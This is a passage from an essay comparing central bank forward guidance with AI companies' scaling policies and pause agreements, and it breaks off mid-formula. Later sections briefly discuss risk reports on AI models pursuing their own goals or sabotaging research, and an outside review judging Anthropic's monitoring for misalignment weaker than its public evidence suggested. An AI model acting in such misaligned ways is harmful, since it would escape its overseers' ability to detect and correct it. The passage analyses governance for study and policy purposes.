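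The most serious difference is that an AI company may not always face another period. Barro and Gordon's central bank keeps its word because people can distrust it in the next period. The same is true of an AI company after ordinary failures, such as a faulty product or a late safety report. But after a catastrophe that ended the industry or killed a large part of the population, there would be no later period in which to punish anyone. A company may also expect its next model to put it so far ahead that other people's trust no longer matters. Its position is then close to that of a player who knows which period is the last, and in that case promises unravel.

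Fear of a catastrophe could partly replace fear of punishment as a reason for AI companies to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a slower, steady pace. Whenever the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh work out when the companies would slow to the pace of safety research without any government making them.

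In the simplest version, the risk does not depend on how far ahead of safety the companies are. Suppose, using my own illustrative numbers rather than Fudenberg and Koh's, that developing at full speed raises a company's profits by 30 per cent a year, that a rival doing the same lowers them by 20 per cent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. The lower cut-off is then 0.5 × (30 − 20), or 5 per cent a year, and the upper one is 0.5 × 30, or 15 per cent.

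- If the risk of disaster is below 5 per cent a year, the two companies can't sustain a slower pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between 5 and 15 per cent, racing and restraint can both last, and each company's choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- Above 15 per cent, a company would sometimes slow down even if its rival never did, so endless racing can't last.

A credible announcement is most useful in the middle range, where both companies would prefer restraint but neither wants to try it alone. The companies in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies also cared about the harm to everyone else. Behaviour also depends on how likely the companies believe catastrophe is, so a company that thinks it very unlikely will race whatever the true risk.

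Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company can develop a model internally, and build up a lead, long before its rival sees the model and reacts. With the numbers above, a risk of 6 per cent a year and profits discounted at 12 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that restraint lasts only if internal models become public within about 17 months. If the risk is 5.1 per cent, they must become public in less than two months.

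Governments have a version of the same problem, and for them the limits change over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. If one country advanced in secret and the other found out too late to respond, the cheating would go unpunished, so each country has to be able to detect cheating and respond in time. But both countries' computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a secret dash to the frontier would take less time every month.

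In Gan's example, the trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Two years into a pause in development, it would need only 5.7 months. The agreement holds while the catch-up time is above 6.9 months, so it lasts until nearly 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. A central bank's promise can stay equally believable for decades if its circumstances don't change, but in Gan's example a five-year pause would stop being believable in its second year, even if neither government had changed its mind.

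## Choosing between a date and a condition

Circumstances can change a great deal over the life of a commitment, so whoever makes one has to decide whether to tie it to a date or a condition. A date-based commitment is tied to the calendar, like a company's promise not to release a model before June. A condition-based commitment depends on a measurable event, such as a model passing a capability test. People can easily remember a date and plan around it, but the date may turn out to be wrong. A condition lets the timing adjust to events, provided people understand the condition and it measures the right thing.

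Central banks have tried both, and some of their mistakes would be easy to repeat in AI.

### A forecast or a promise

Forward guidance is a central bank's public statement about how it will set interest rates in future. Central banks relied on it heavily after the 2008 financial crisis, when they had already cut short-term rates almost to zero and wanted to make borrowing cheaper still. A bank that offers a two-year loan cares about short-term rates in both years. Ignoring any extra charge for risk, the two-year rate is roughly

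(rate this year + expected rate next year) ÷ 2

If the short-term rate is zero and lenders expect it to rise to 2 per cent next year, a two-year loan costs about 1 per cent a year. If the central bank persuades them the rate will stay at zero, the loan costs almost nothing, even though today's rate hasn't changed.

In January 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it expected interest rates to stay exceptionally low until at least late 2014. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that people could take this in two ways. It could be a forecast that the economy would stay weak until then and that the Fed would respond as it always did to a weak economy. The paper calls this "Delphic" guidance, after the Greek oracle. Or it could be a promise to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner, which the paper calls "Odyssean",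 after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens.

The Fed's wording could be read as either a forecast or a promise. A business that read it as a forecast would learn that the Fed expected almost three bad years and have a reason to invest less, while one that read it as a promise could look forward to cheap loans during the recovery and have a reason to invest more. Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper, regularly attended the meetings where the Fed agreed its wording, but he and his colleagues analysed it using only public information.

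Professional forecasters seem to have treated the Fed's guidance mostly as forecasts, at least before the financial crisis. Between 1994 and 2007, when the Fed unexpectedly hinted at higher rates, forecasters lowered their predictions of unemployment and raised their predictions of inflation. Higher rates should raise unemployment and lower inflation, so the forecasters had apparently concluded that the Fed knew something good about the economy. A follow-up paper, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2017), attributed these odd reactions entirely to the forecasts contained in the Fed's guidance.

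Central banks also have a reason to leave it unclear whether a statement is a forecast or a promise. A statement that sounds like a promise lowers borrowing costs today, and if it becomes inconvenient, the bank can say it was only a forecast. An AI company that "expects" to have better security before its next launch can make the same excuse, because its statement could be a prediction of how quickly its engineers will work or a promise to hold the launch until they finish.

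### The Federal Reserve replaces a date

In August 2011 the Fed expected not to raise interest rates until at least mid-2013. It later moved this date to late 2014, and then to mid-2015. Each change could have meant either that the economy looked worse or that the Fed had become more willing to keep rates low.

In December 2012 the Federal Reserve switched to a condition. It would keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 per cent, its inflation forecast for one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5 per cent, and longer-term inflation expectations stayed under control. Unemployment was then 7.7 per cent. Evans had suggested a similar rule in 2011, with limits of 7 per cent for unemployment and 3 per cent for inflation.

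Fed chairman Ben Bernanke said the change did not alter the Fed's expectation that it would raise rates in 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*. The advantage was that the Fed would no longer need to announce a new date whenever the outlook changed. If jobs recovered quickly, people could work out for themselves that rates might rise sooner.

Jobs did recover quickly. Unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent in 2014, but the Fed had abandoned that threshold in March and didn't raise rates until December 2015. Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019) note in *Can more public information raise uncertainty?* that many people thought the Fed had departed from its own guidance. Strictly, it hadn't, because the guidance covered only what the Fed would do while unemployment was above 6.5 per cent.

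### The Bank of England's threshold arrives early

On 7 August 2013, soon after Mark Carney became governor, the Bank of England similarly said it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5 per cent until unemployment had fallen from 7.8 per cent to 7 per cent. City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* calculated that this would take about 750,000 more jobs.

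The guidance had three escape clauses, which the Bank called knockouts. It would lapse if the Bank thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least 2.5 per cent, if the public's expectations of inflation were no longer under control, or if low rates threatened financial stability. In a letter reproduced by Business Insider's *Bank Of England Announces Big Change To Monetary Policy* (2013), Carney also told the finance minister that 7 per cent unemployment was not a target and that reaching it would not automatically lead to a rate increase.

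The drafting was careful, but market interest rates rose over the following weeks. The Bank of England's *Minutes September 2013* (2013) suggest several reasons, including good economic news and events in the United States. Investors may also have expected a lower threshold or looser knockouts. If so, some of them took the announcement as a sign that rates would rise sooner than they had thought.

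Unemployment fell much faster than the Bank had forecast. It dropped by 0.7 percentage points in six months, to 7.1 per cent in the three months to November 2013, when the Bank had expected a fall of 0.8 points to take about three years. Wages and prices weren't rising in a way that would have justified higher interest rates, so in February 2014 the Bank replaced the threshold with a vaguer description of how much spare capacity it thought the economy had. It next changed interest rates in August 2016, when it cut them, and it didn't raise them until November 2017.

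People could therefore learn very little from the threshold about when rates would rise. The Bank had picked unemployment as a stand-in for inflationary pressure, but unemployment almost immediately stopped being a reliable guide to it. AI regulators face the same risk with training compute, which can stop being a reliable guide to what models can do.

### Australia's "2024"

In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) set a condition for raising its main interest rate. It said it would not do so until the country was making progress towards full employment and the bank was confident that inflation would stay between 2 and 3 per cent. That October it added that it didn't expect to raise rates for at least three years, and in February 2021 it changed this to "until 2024 at the earliest".

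The RBA also backed the date by buying government bonds to hold the interest rate on those maturing in April 2024 at 0.1 per cent. Any hint of an earlier increase in its main rate would have undermined these purchases. It abandoned the bond target in November 2021, as inflation rose. It raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point on 3 May 2022 and by another half a point in June.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* concedes that many people saw the increase as a broken promise and that this did "considerable reputational damage". The bank's governor, Philip Lowe, had told a journalist in February 2021, "I haven't pledged anything", but the public remembered 2024 without the conditions attached to it. The people with the least expertise in judging the date were the most likely to take it literally, whereas financial markets had begun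 to price in earlier increases around the time the bank first mentioned 2024.

The review blames several choices. The bank had focused on insuring against a very bad economy and never said publicly what it would do if the economy did better than expected. It had considered describing the uncertainty more fully but feared this would "muddy" the message. It also said that wages would probably need to grow by more than 3 per cent a year before inflation settled in its target range, and some commentators took this to be a wage target. The review concludes that, in hindsight, a shorter or less specific timeframe and a condition about inflation alone would have been preferable.

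The guidance probably helped at first. On the day of the March 2020 announcement, the three-year government bond rate fell by 0.24 percentage points to 0.34 per cent, although the bank announced other measures with the guidance and can't separate their effects. Short promises were less risky. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand committed in March 2020 to hold its rate for at least a year, did so, and then switched to a condition.

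### Which kinds of guidance reduced uncertainty

Ehrmann and colleagues compared guidance from six central banks, using data up to 2016 from periods when the banks' rates were at or below 1 per cent. They measured how strongly two-year government bond rates reacted to economic news such as job figures. If people are sure what a central bank will do, news should hardly move these bond rates. They also measured how much professional forecasters disagreed about interest rates a year ahead.

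| Kind of guidance | Reaction of bond rates to news | Disagreement among forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ("for an extended period") | About the same as with no guidance | About the same |
| Condition | Smaller | Roughly halved |
| Date more than 18 months away | Almost none | Almost none |
| Date 18 months away or less | Larger | Slightly larger, if anything |

The last row is odd, since telling people more shouldn't make them less certain. Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *How to signal the future path of interest rates?*, a plain summary of the research. Investors learn partly from market prices, which combine what many people know. When a central bank speaks, investors rely less on their own information, so prices reflect less of it. A weak announcement may therefore take away more information than it adds.

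Jeffrey Campbell (2019), in *Comment on “Can more public information raise uncertainty?”*, urged caution about this result. A simpler problem is that much of the difference between the rows for long and short dates could be a difference between the Fed and the other central banks. The Fed's dates were on average more than two years away, while those of the Canadian and euro-area central banks were eight or nine months away.

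Distant dates do best in the table, but it measures how certain people were, not whether they were right. The Australian case, which came after the period the data cover, shows the harm in making people very certain of something the central bank can't deliver. A condition reduces uncertainty by less because people keep watching the thing it depends on, as they should. Before the pandemic, academic economists preferred conditions by a large margin and central bank governors preferred open-ended statements, according to a survey that Ehrmann and colleagues cite. Both groups liked dates least.

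### Saying less in 2026

Central bankers have since become warier of guidance in general. Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Fed in 2026, has long argued that it commits officials to a course even though the economic data may change. At the June meeting he declined to contribute to the "dot plot", a chart of where each official thinks rates should go, leaving it with 18 entries instead of 19. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that he compared his colleagues' entries to pencil marks. The Fed also removed wording that had hinted at lower rates. The New York Sun's *Warsh Finds Support From European Central Bank Leaders on Ending Forward Guidance* (2026) reported sympathy for this approach in Europe.

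The Fed was still reviewing the dot plot at the end of November. Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University, wants it to keep publishing forecasts but change the date they refer to, which is now the end of a calendar year. By September, investors tend to treat the year-end figure as a promise. Hilsenrath counted 39 important turning points in Fed policy since 2007, about two-thirds of them in the last months of the year, according to 金融界's *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测* (2026). Forecasts that always looked 12 months ahead would not single out December. The Bank of England's November report instead set out a main forecast with two alternatives.

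Saying less also causes problems. *Silence isn't golden for a world looking to Kevin Warsh's Fed* (Spiro, 2026) accepts that guidance often backfired but argues that informing markets is still part of the Fed's job. When the institution says less, people also pay more attention to individual officials. In *Interrogating confusion at the Fed* (Sahm, 2026), the economist Claudia Sahm complained of confusion and advised readers to follow John Williams, the committee's vice chair, to learn what the committee thought. In November another Fed official, Christopher Waller, openly supported a December increase while Warsh was refusing to give routine signals.

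An AI regulator has less freedom than a central bank to keep quiet about its plans. The bank can change its rate in an afternoon without anybody else having to prepare, but AI developers need time to hire evaluators and write safety procedures. The regulator therefore has to tell them something early and word it carefully.

### How to word a condition

A date usually suits duties that take a known amount of preparation, such as documentation, which is probably why fixed dates were the better choice for the EU's high-risk rules. A condition suits a safeguard that is needed only once models can do something dangerous, since nobody knows when that will be. The three central banks' experience suggests how to write such a condition.

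Whoever makes the statement should say in the same sentence whether it is a forecast or a promise. Lowe denied in a question-and-answer session that the date was a promise, but this did little good because the date was in the monthly announcements. An organisation that wants to publish both a forecast and a promise should put them in separate documents and give the forecast as a range.

The condition needs a named measure and someone independent to report it. The Bank of England specified the headline unemployment rate from the Labour Force Survey, which the national statistics office publishes, so no one could argue about whether it had reached 7 per cent. Its inflation knockout was weaker because it depended on the Bank's own opinion of future inflation. An AI company has even more control over its measure than a central bank, since it can decide when and how thoroughly to test a model.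 One measure closely tied to the danger is also better than several loosely related ones, as the confusion over Australian wages showed.

Escape clauses belong in the original announcement, where people can take them into account. They can have side effects, as strict knockouts may have pushed British interest rates up, but an exception that appears only when the company needs it looks like a broken promise. The RBA's omission is the easier one to make in AI, because a company may plan carefully for a dangerous model and forget to say what it will do if the safeguard turns out to be unnecessary.

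An announcement should also say what happens once the condition is met. Both the Fed and the Bank of England promised not to raise rates before their thresholds were reached and left themselves free to decide afterwards. People tend to assume that action will soon follow. Most respondents to a Reuters survey in late 2013 expected the Bank to raise rates within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7 per cent, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes November 2013* (2013), even though Carney had ruled out an automatic increase. A company that promises to pause when a model passes a test should therefore say what would end the pause.

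Finally, the condition shouldn't catch its author unprepared. The time until it arrives is

(threshold − current score) ÷ increase per month

and the drafter should use the fastest plausible increase, not the expected one. British unemployment fell more than five times as fast as the Bank forecast. AI capability could surprise people by as much.

### Rewriting a vague pledge

Suppose an AI company announces, "We take security seriously and expect to have much stronger protection in place before our models become dangerous, probably by 2028." This pledge has most of the faults above. "Expect" could introduce a forecast or a promise, the company doesn't define "dangerous", and people are likely to remember only the date.

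The company is worried that thieves could steal a model that is good at hacking and use it to attack computer networks. It could write this instead:

| New wording | What the company has chosen |
|---|---|
| "This is a promise. We publish our forecasts separately." | A promise with no date in it |
| "Before each launch, and before wide use inside the company, an outside evaluator will give the model 20 simulated attacks to carry out, with its safeguards switched off, and publish how many succeed." | The measure and who reads it |
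| "When a model first succeeds at four, we will start upgrading our security to a published standard." | An early warning, in case progress is fast |
| "If a model succeeds at ten or more, only the team testing it may use it until an outside auditor confirms the upgrade." | What the condition starts and what ends it |
| "After that we may launch the model, but we do not promise to." | No automatic launch |
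| "The one exception is a written request from the national cybersecurity agency to use the model against an attack in progress. It lasts at most 30 days, and we will announce it within two days." | An escape clause that the company can't invoke by itself |

In a real pledge, the company would name the evaluator, the auditor and the standard. The warning level comes from the formula. If the upgrade takes six months and the fastest plausible progress is one more successful attack a month, the work has to start at four successful attacks, six below the limit of ten.

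That works if scores rise gradually, but a new model might jump from two successes to twelve. The company would then have to hold it for the full six months. In the earlier toy case, breaking a promise cost $2 billion and holding back a very valuable model cost $300 million a week, so a 26-week hold would cost $7.8 billion. Few people should believe that promise, however well the company words it. The company could make it more believable by starting the upgrade now, so that a sudden jump would leave only a few weeks of work.

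The test could also go out of date, as the Bank of England's threshold did. Developers might train models on similar attacks, or real networks might change so much that the simulated ones no longer resemble them. The pledge should let the evaluator replace the attacks, but require the evaluator to publish the current model's score on both the old set and the new one. Otherwise a company close to reaching ten could press for a harder test, and outsiders could not tell whether the model had become safer or the test had become harder.

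## Judging AI companies' scaling policies as commitments

Since 2023, AI companies have published their own condition-based commitments, called scaling policies. In the oldest, Anthropic at first promised to stop training and releasing models if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew that promise in 2026. The policy's eight revisions are some of the best evidence of what happens to a voluntary threshold as models approach it.

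### If-then commitments

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, set out the basic form of these commitments in a 2024 primer. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, delaying release or further development if it needs more time. In the main example, X is the ability to guide a beginner through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could offer such a model only in ways that reliably stopped a determined user from getting that help. It would also have to store the model's weights where terrorists were very unlikely to steal them.

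People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on such a promise. Those who expect the models soon can expect the promise to bring safeguards soon, while those who expect them later can expect it to require little besides testing until then.

It is hard to tell whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met. Ideally, developers would give beginners a laboratory and the model, then see whether they could make and release a biological weapon. Nobody can run that test, so developers use easier substitutes, such as biology questions. A model that does badly on them is probably safe in this respect, but one that does well may still be little use to a terrorist. The developer then has to rely on its own judgement when it has the most to lose from the answer.

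OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks. OpenAI's early framework allowed it to release a model only if it rated the model's risk "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but didn't specify which safeguards went with which capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, reported from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had produced theirs. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, 11 companies besides Anthropic had frameworks by March 2026.

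### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company promised to pause development and release if its models needed the next level's safeguards before it could put them in place. It also promised to define each level's tests by the time it built models at the level below.

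Anthropic later changed several requirements close to the time when they would have mattered:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three | Its latest evaluations had finished three days late |
| 31 March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | It released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, 52 days later |
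| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | It released Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| 24 February 2026 | Dropped the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work | Two weeks earlier it had said the threshold was getting harder to rule out |

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, lists these changes in its changelog. On its website, Anthropic (2026) calls the March 2025 changes minor and mentions a new promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, but does not mention the promise it dropped. Dropping that promise may have made little practical difference, because Anthropic had already described the next thresholds and tested Opus 4 against them.

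The May 2025 change is harder to excuse. Previously, the only insiders excluded from the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against were the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The change excluded other sophisticated insiders too. Anthropic argued that a weapon-maker was more likely to get help by tricking the model than by stealing it. Critics replied that outsiders didn't know how many employees now fell outside the standard, and that a company shouldn't lower a standard days before it has to meet it.

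In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, gave some support to the critics' suspicion. He wrote that some people had understood ASL-3 to mean that even skilled employees with authorised access couldn't steal the weights, and that meeting that standard in the time available would have been unrealistic.

The timing is on record, but Anthropic's motive is not, and the claim that it changed the standard so that it could release Opus 4 is only an inference. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* gives some evidence against that claim, since it says the company applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 before it was sure that the model needed it. A company determined to avoid the stricter level could have claimed that the model didn't need it.

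The threshold that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 applied to AI that does AI research. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, two weeks before dropping the threshold, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached it, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, thereby doing much of what the threshold would have required.

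In its place, Anthropic kept a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–24 rate into one. It reworded this threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross it if AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows progress, leaving the overall pace no faster than before. Anthropic wants to identify runaway self-improvement, and progress that stays on trend is some evidence against that. But a company could hand most of its research to AI without crossing this threshold.

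### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep, on its own, safeguards at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones. Stronger measures, such as security that could resist government hackers, became recommendations for the whole industry.

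Anthropic also began publishing two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. These reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, which is a real improvement over earlier reports because an unreleased model can also do harm.

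The main reason Anthropic gave was that if one careful company stopped while its rivals continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

Karnofsky adds a reason from inside Anthropic, whose leaders thought their models might well reach thresholds requiring protection against government hackers within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without something close to a pause, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been very damaging, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

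A pause might also have failed to alarm anyone, because a company can spend a long time no longer able to show that a model is safe but also unable to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025 because it couldn't make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

### The case against the rewrite

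Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but mostly changed their minds. They object that a company will attract less scrutiny for releasing a model after admitting high risk in a report than for breaking a promise to pause. They add that other companies may copy the weaker promise without publishing the new reports. But Williams and Freund never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure.

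Other critics complained more broadly that scaling policies had drawn talent and money away from work on laws that would slow AI directly, such as those imposing liability for harm. But Williams and Freund count California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that built on scaling policies.

Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading AI company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of a policy like this. If that is right, the original promise to pause had little credibility, and withdrawing it mostly corrected a false impression that Anthropic had allowed to spread.

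The old policy still changed behaviour, because staff didn't want the company to miss a public target. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, which took cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. This fits the finding from monetary economics that people may believe a slightly milder promise when they wouldn't believe the strictest one.

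However, Karnofsky also wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a presumption against change. This would remove most of what makes a voluntary promise binding. If Anthropic abandons a safeguard, the main consequence is that people trust it less. If they forgive every change that comes with a good argument, a company with clever staff can change almost any of its commitments.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

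Anthropic could legally rewrite its policy at any time, and every version had an exception that depended on what other companies did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added similar clauses in 2025.

| Framework | When the company may do less | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe | Little specified |
| Anthropic, 2024 | If a rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
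| OpenAI, April 2025 | If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it adds little to overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | If other organisations don't adopt similar protocols | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Unless it has a clear lead, or every close rival has strong safeguards | Compare itself with rivals in a Risk Report |

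A company is honest about an escape clause if it publishes the clause in advance, and the clause constrains the company somewhat if using it has drawbacks for the company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped design the first scaling policies, proposed a clause with fairly serious drawbacks. A company that carried on because of its rivals would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. OpenAI's clause comes closest to this, because OpenAI has to announce when it uses the clause. But OpenAI also decides whether the risk has changed, so outsiders can easily check only the announcement.

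The other problem is that the exception applies too often. Escape clauses in monetary policy are meant for rare shocks, but an AI company will usually have at least one rival with weaker safeguards, so an exception for that situation applies most of the time the promise is supposed to matter. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that Anthropic's older clause was transparent but calls it a relaxation of commitments that did nothing to reduce harm.

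Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were careless. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and promises to delay a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the AI-research threshold, in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, it will delay until it matches them.

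Neither promise covers a close race in which one company is careless. The requirement that every rival be careful is also hard to meet. Suppose four companies are close behind, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards and being able to prove it. The chance that all four meet both conditions is only 41 per cent.

So the new clauses are honest, but they promise little in the situation that worries people most. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* similarly argues that a commitment can "weaken without vanishing" once it depends on rivals. The clauses could still be useful as an offer to competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies would prefer restraint within a certain range of risk, but neither will try it alone. A promise to match careful competitors suits that range, provided each company can see what the others are doing.

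(In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but being free to pause is not the same as promising to.)

### How far companies have kept their promises

The broadest evidence on compliance concerns earlier promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies since July 2023. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

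The researchers scored only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders couldn't check the promises than that companies broke them. For someone deciding whether to rely on a promise, though, the two problems are almost equally bad.

Anthropic reviewed its own record after the first year and reported four shortfalls, including the late evaluations. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated the model and wrongly placed it below a threshold. In another area, the tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of the shortfalls had made its models much riskier, and the new version of the policy relaxed or clarified several of the requirements it had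 missed. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the shortfalls, but a company is unlikely to volunteer its worst failures.

An outside review is more informative. In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

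METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone reading only the published report would have been too reassured. The conclusion may also not hold for long, because it rests mainly on limits to what the models can do, and each new model will probably have fewer limits.

### Acting before a threshold arrives

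Knowing about future thresholds has changed what at least one company, Anthropic, does before reaching them, and some of the changes were good. The Carnegie Endowment quotes the company as saying that its security and testing teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for ASL-3. Karnofsky writes that researchers prioritized a new filter to block questions about weapons largely because the policy had put pressure on them to have one. These are the company's own accounts, but they are specific, and Anthropic did launch Opus 4 with the filter.

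There is no public evidence that a company has rushed a release to avoid a stricter level of its own scaling policy. Rushing would also make little sense, because these policies normally apply to a model based on what it can do, and an earlier launch wouldn't exempt it. A company could miss a dangerous capability by testing less thoroughly, but it could do that without launching early.

Moving the threshold is much easier, and Anthropic has changed its requirements repeatedly. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But Anthropic weakened several requirements shortly before they would have applied or soon after they had become awkward. Karnofsky's account of pressure makes this timing less likely to be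 a coincidence, but it doesn't show why Anthropic made any particular change, and the company often had a plausible technical reason.

The distant thresholds seem to have had the worst effect. ASL-3 was close and achievable, so staff worked towards it. Karnofsky describes the ASL-4 goals as so daunting and abstract that the company could either try long shots or improve security bit by bit and hope it wouldn't have to meet the requirements soon. This resembles a vendor waiting to see whether a rule survives, but here the company had written the rule itself.

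### What could bind a company

Outside reviewers help only if the company can't easily avoid them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy guarantees an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so when it redefined its AI-research threshold in July, it also changed when it must call in reviewers and when it has promised to delay. Holding reviews on fixed dates would keep their timing from depending on that threshold. An outside party already checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

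Requiring prior notice would impose little burden and would probably be more effective than it sounds. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it can weaken a requirement without notice. If it had to wait 90 days before weakening any requirement, the change of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August, well after the release of Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, postpone the release or openly break its policy. It could go further and promise that a weaker rule will never apply to a model already in training. Changes that make the policy stricter could still take effect at once.

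Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of if-then plans. Each company would state what would trigger action, what it would then do and what resources it had set aside. It could also post a bond, which it would lose if the trigger occurred and it did nothing. The bond would remove the need to rely on a company to punish itself, but somebody independent would still have to decide whether the trigger had occurred.

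Courts might also give voluntary promises some force. Wildeford explains that judges often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies normally do. Once most developers test for dangerous capabilities, one that doesn't is easier to sue. But if the leading companies all drop a safeguard, a court may find it harder to call it normal practice.

Legislation binds companies more strongly than their own policies do, but less than it appears to. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. At its July 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. The law doesn't require prior notice of changes either. A developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and its reasons. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now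 has a separate document for its legal duties. It can therefore weaken its scaling policy without changing the text that the state can enforce.

### Pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when developers can choose whether to make a safety promise but are penalised for breaking it. Two developers race for a large prize. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. One that cuts corners avoids that expense and moves at a higher speed, s, but has a chance d of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

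If both are careful, they share the prize. If both cut corners, they get there s times as fast but keep the winnings only with probability 1 − d. Because the prize is so large, the cost of being careful hardly matters. Cutting corners is better for the pair if s(1 − d) is more than 1, that is, if

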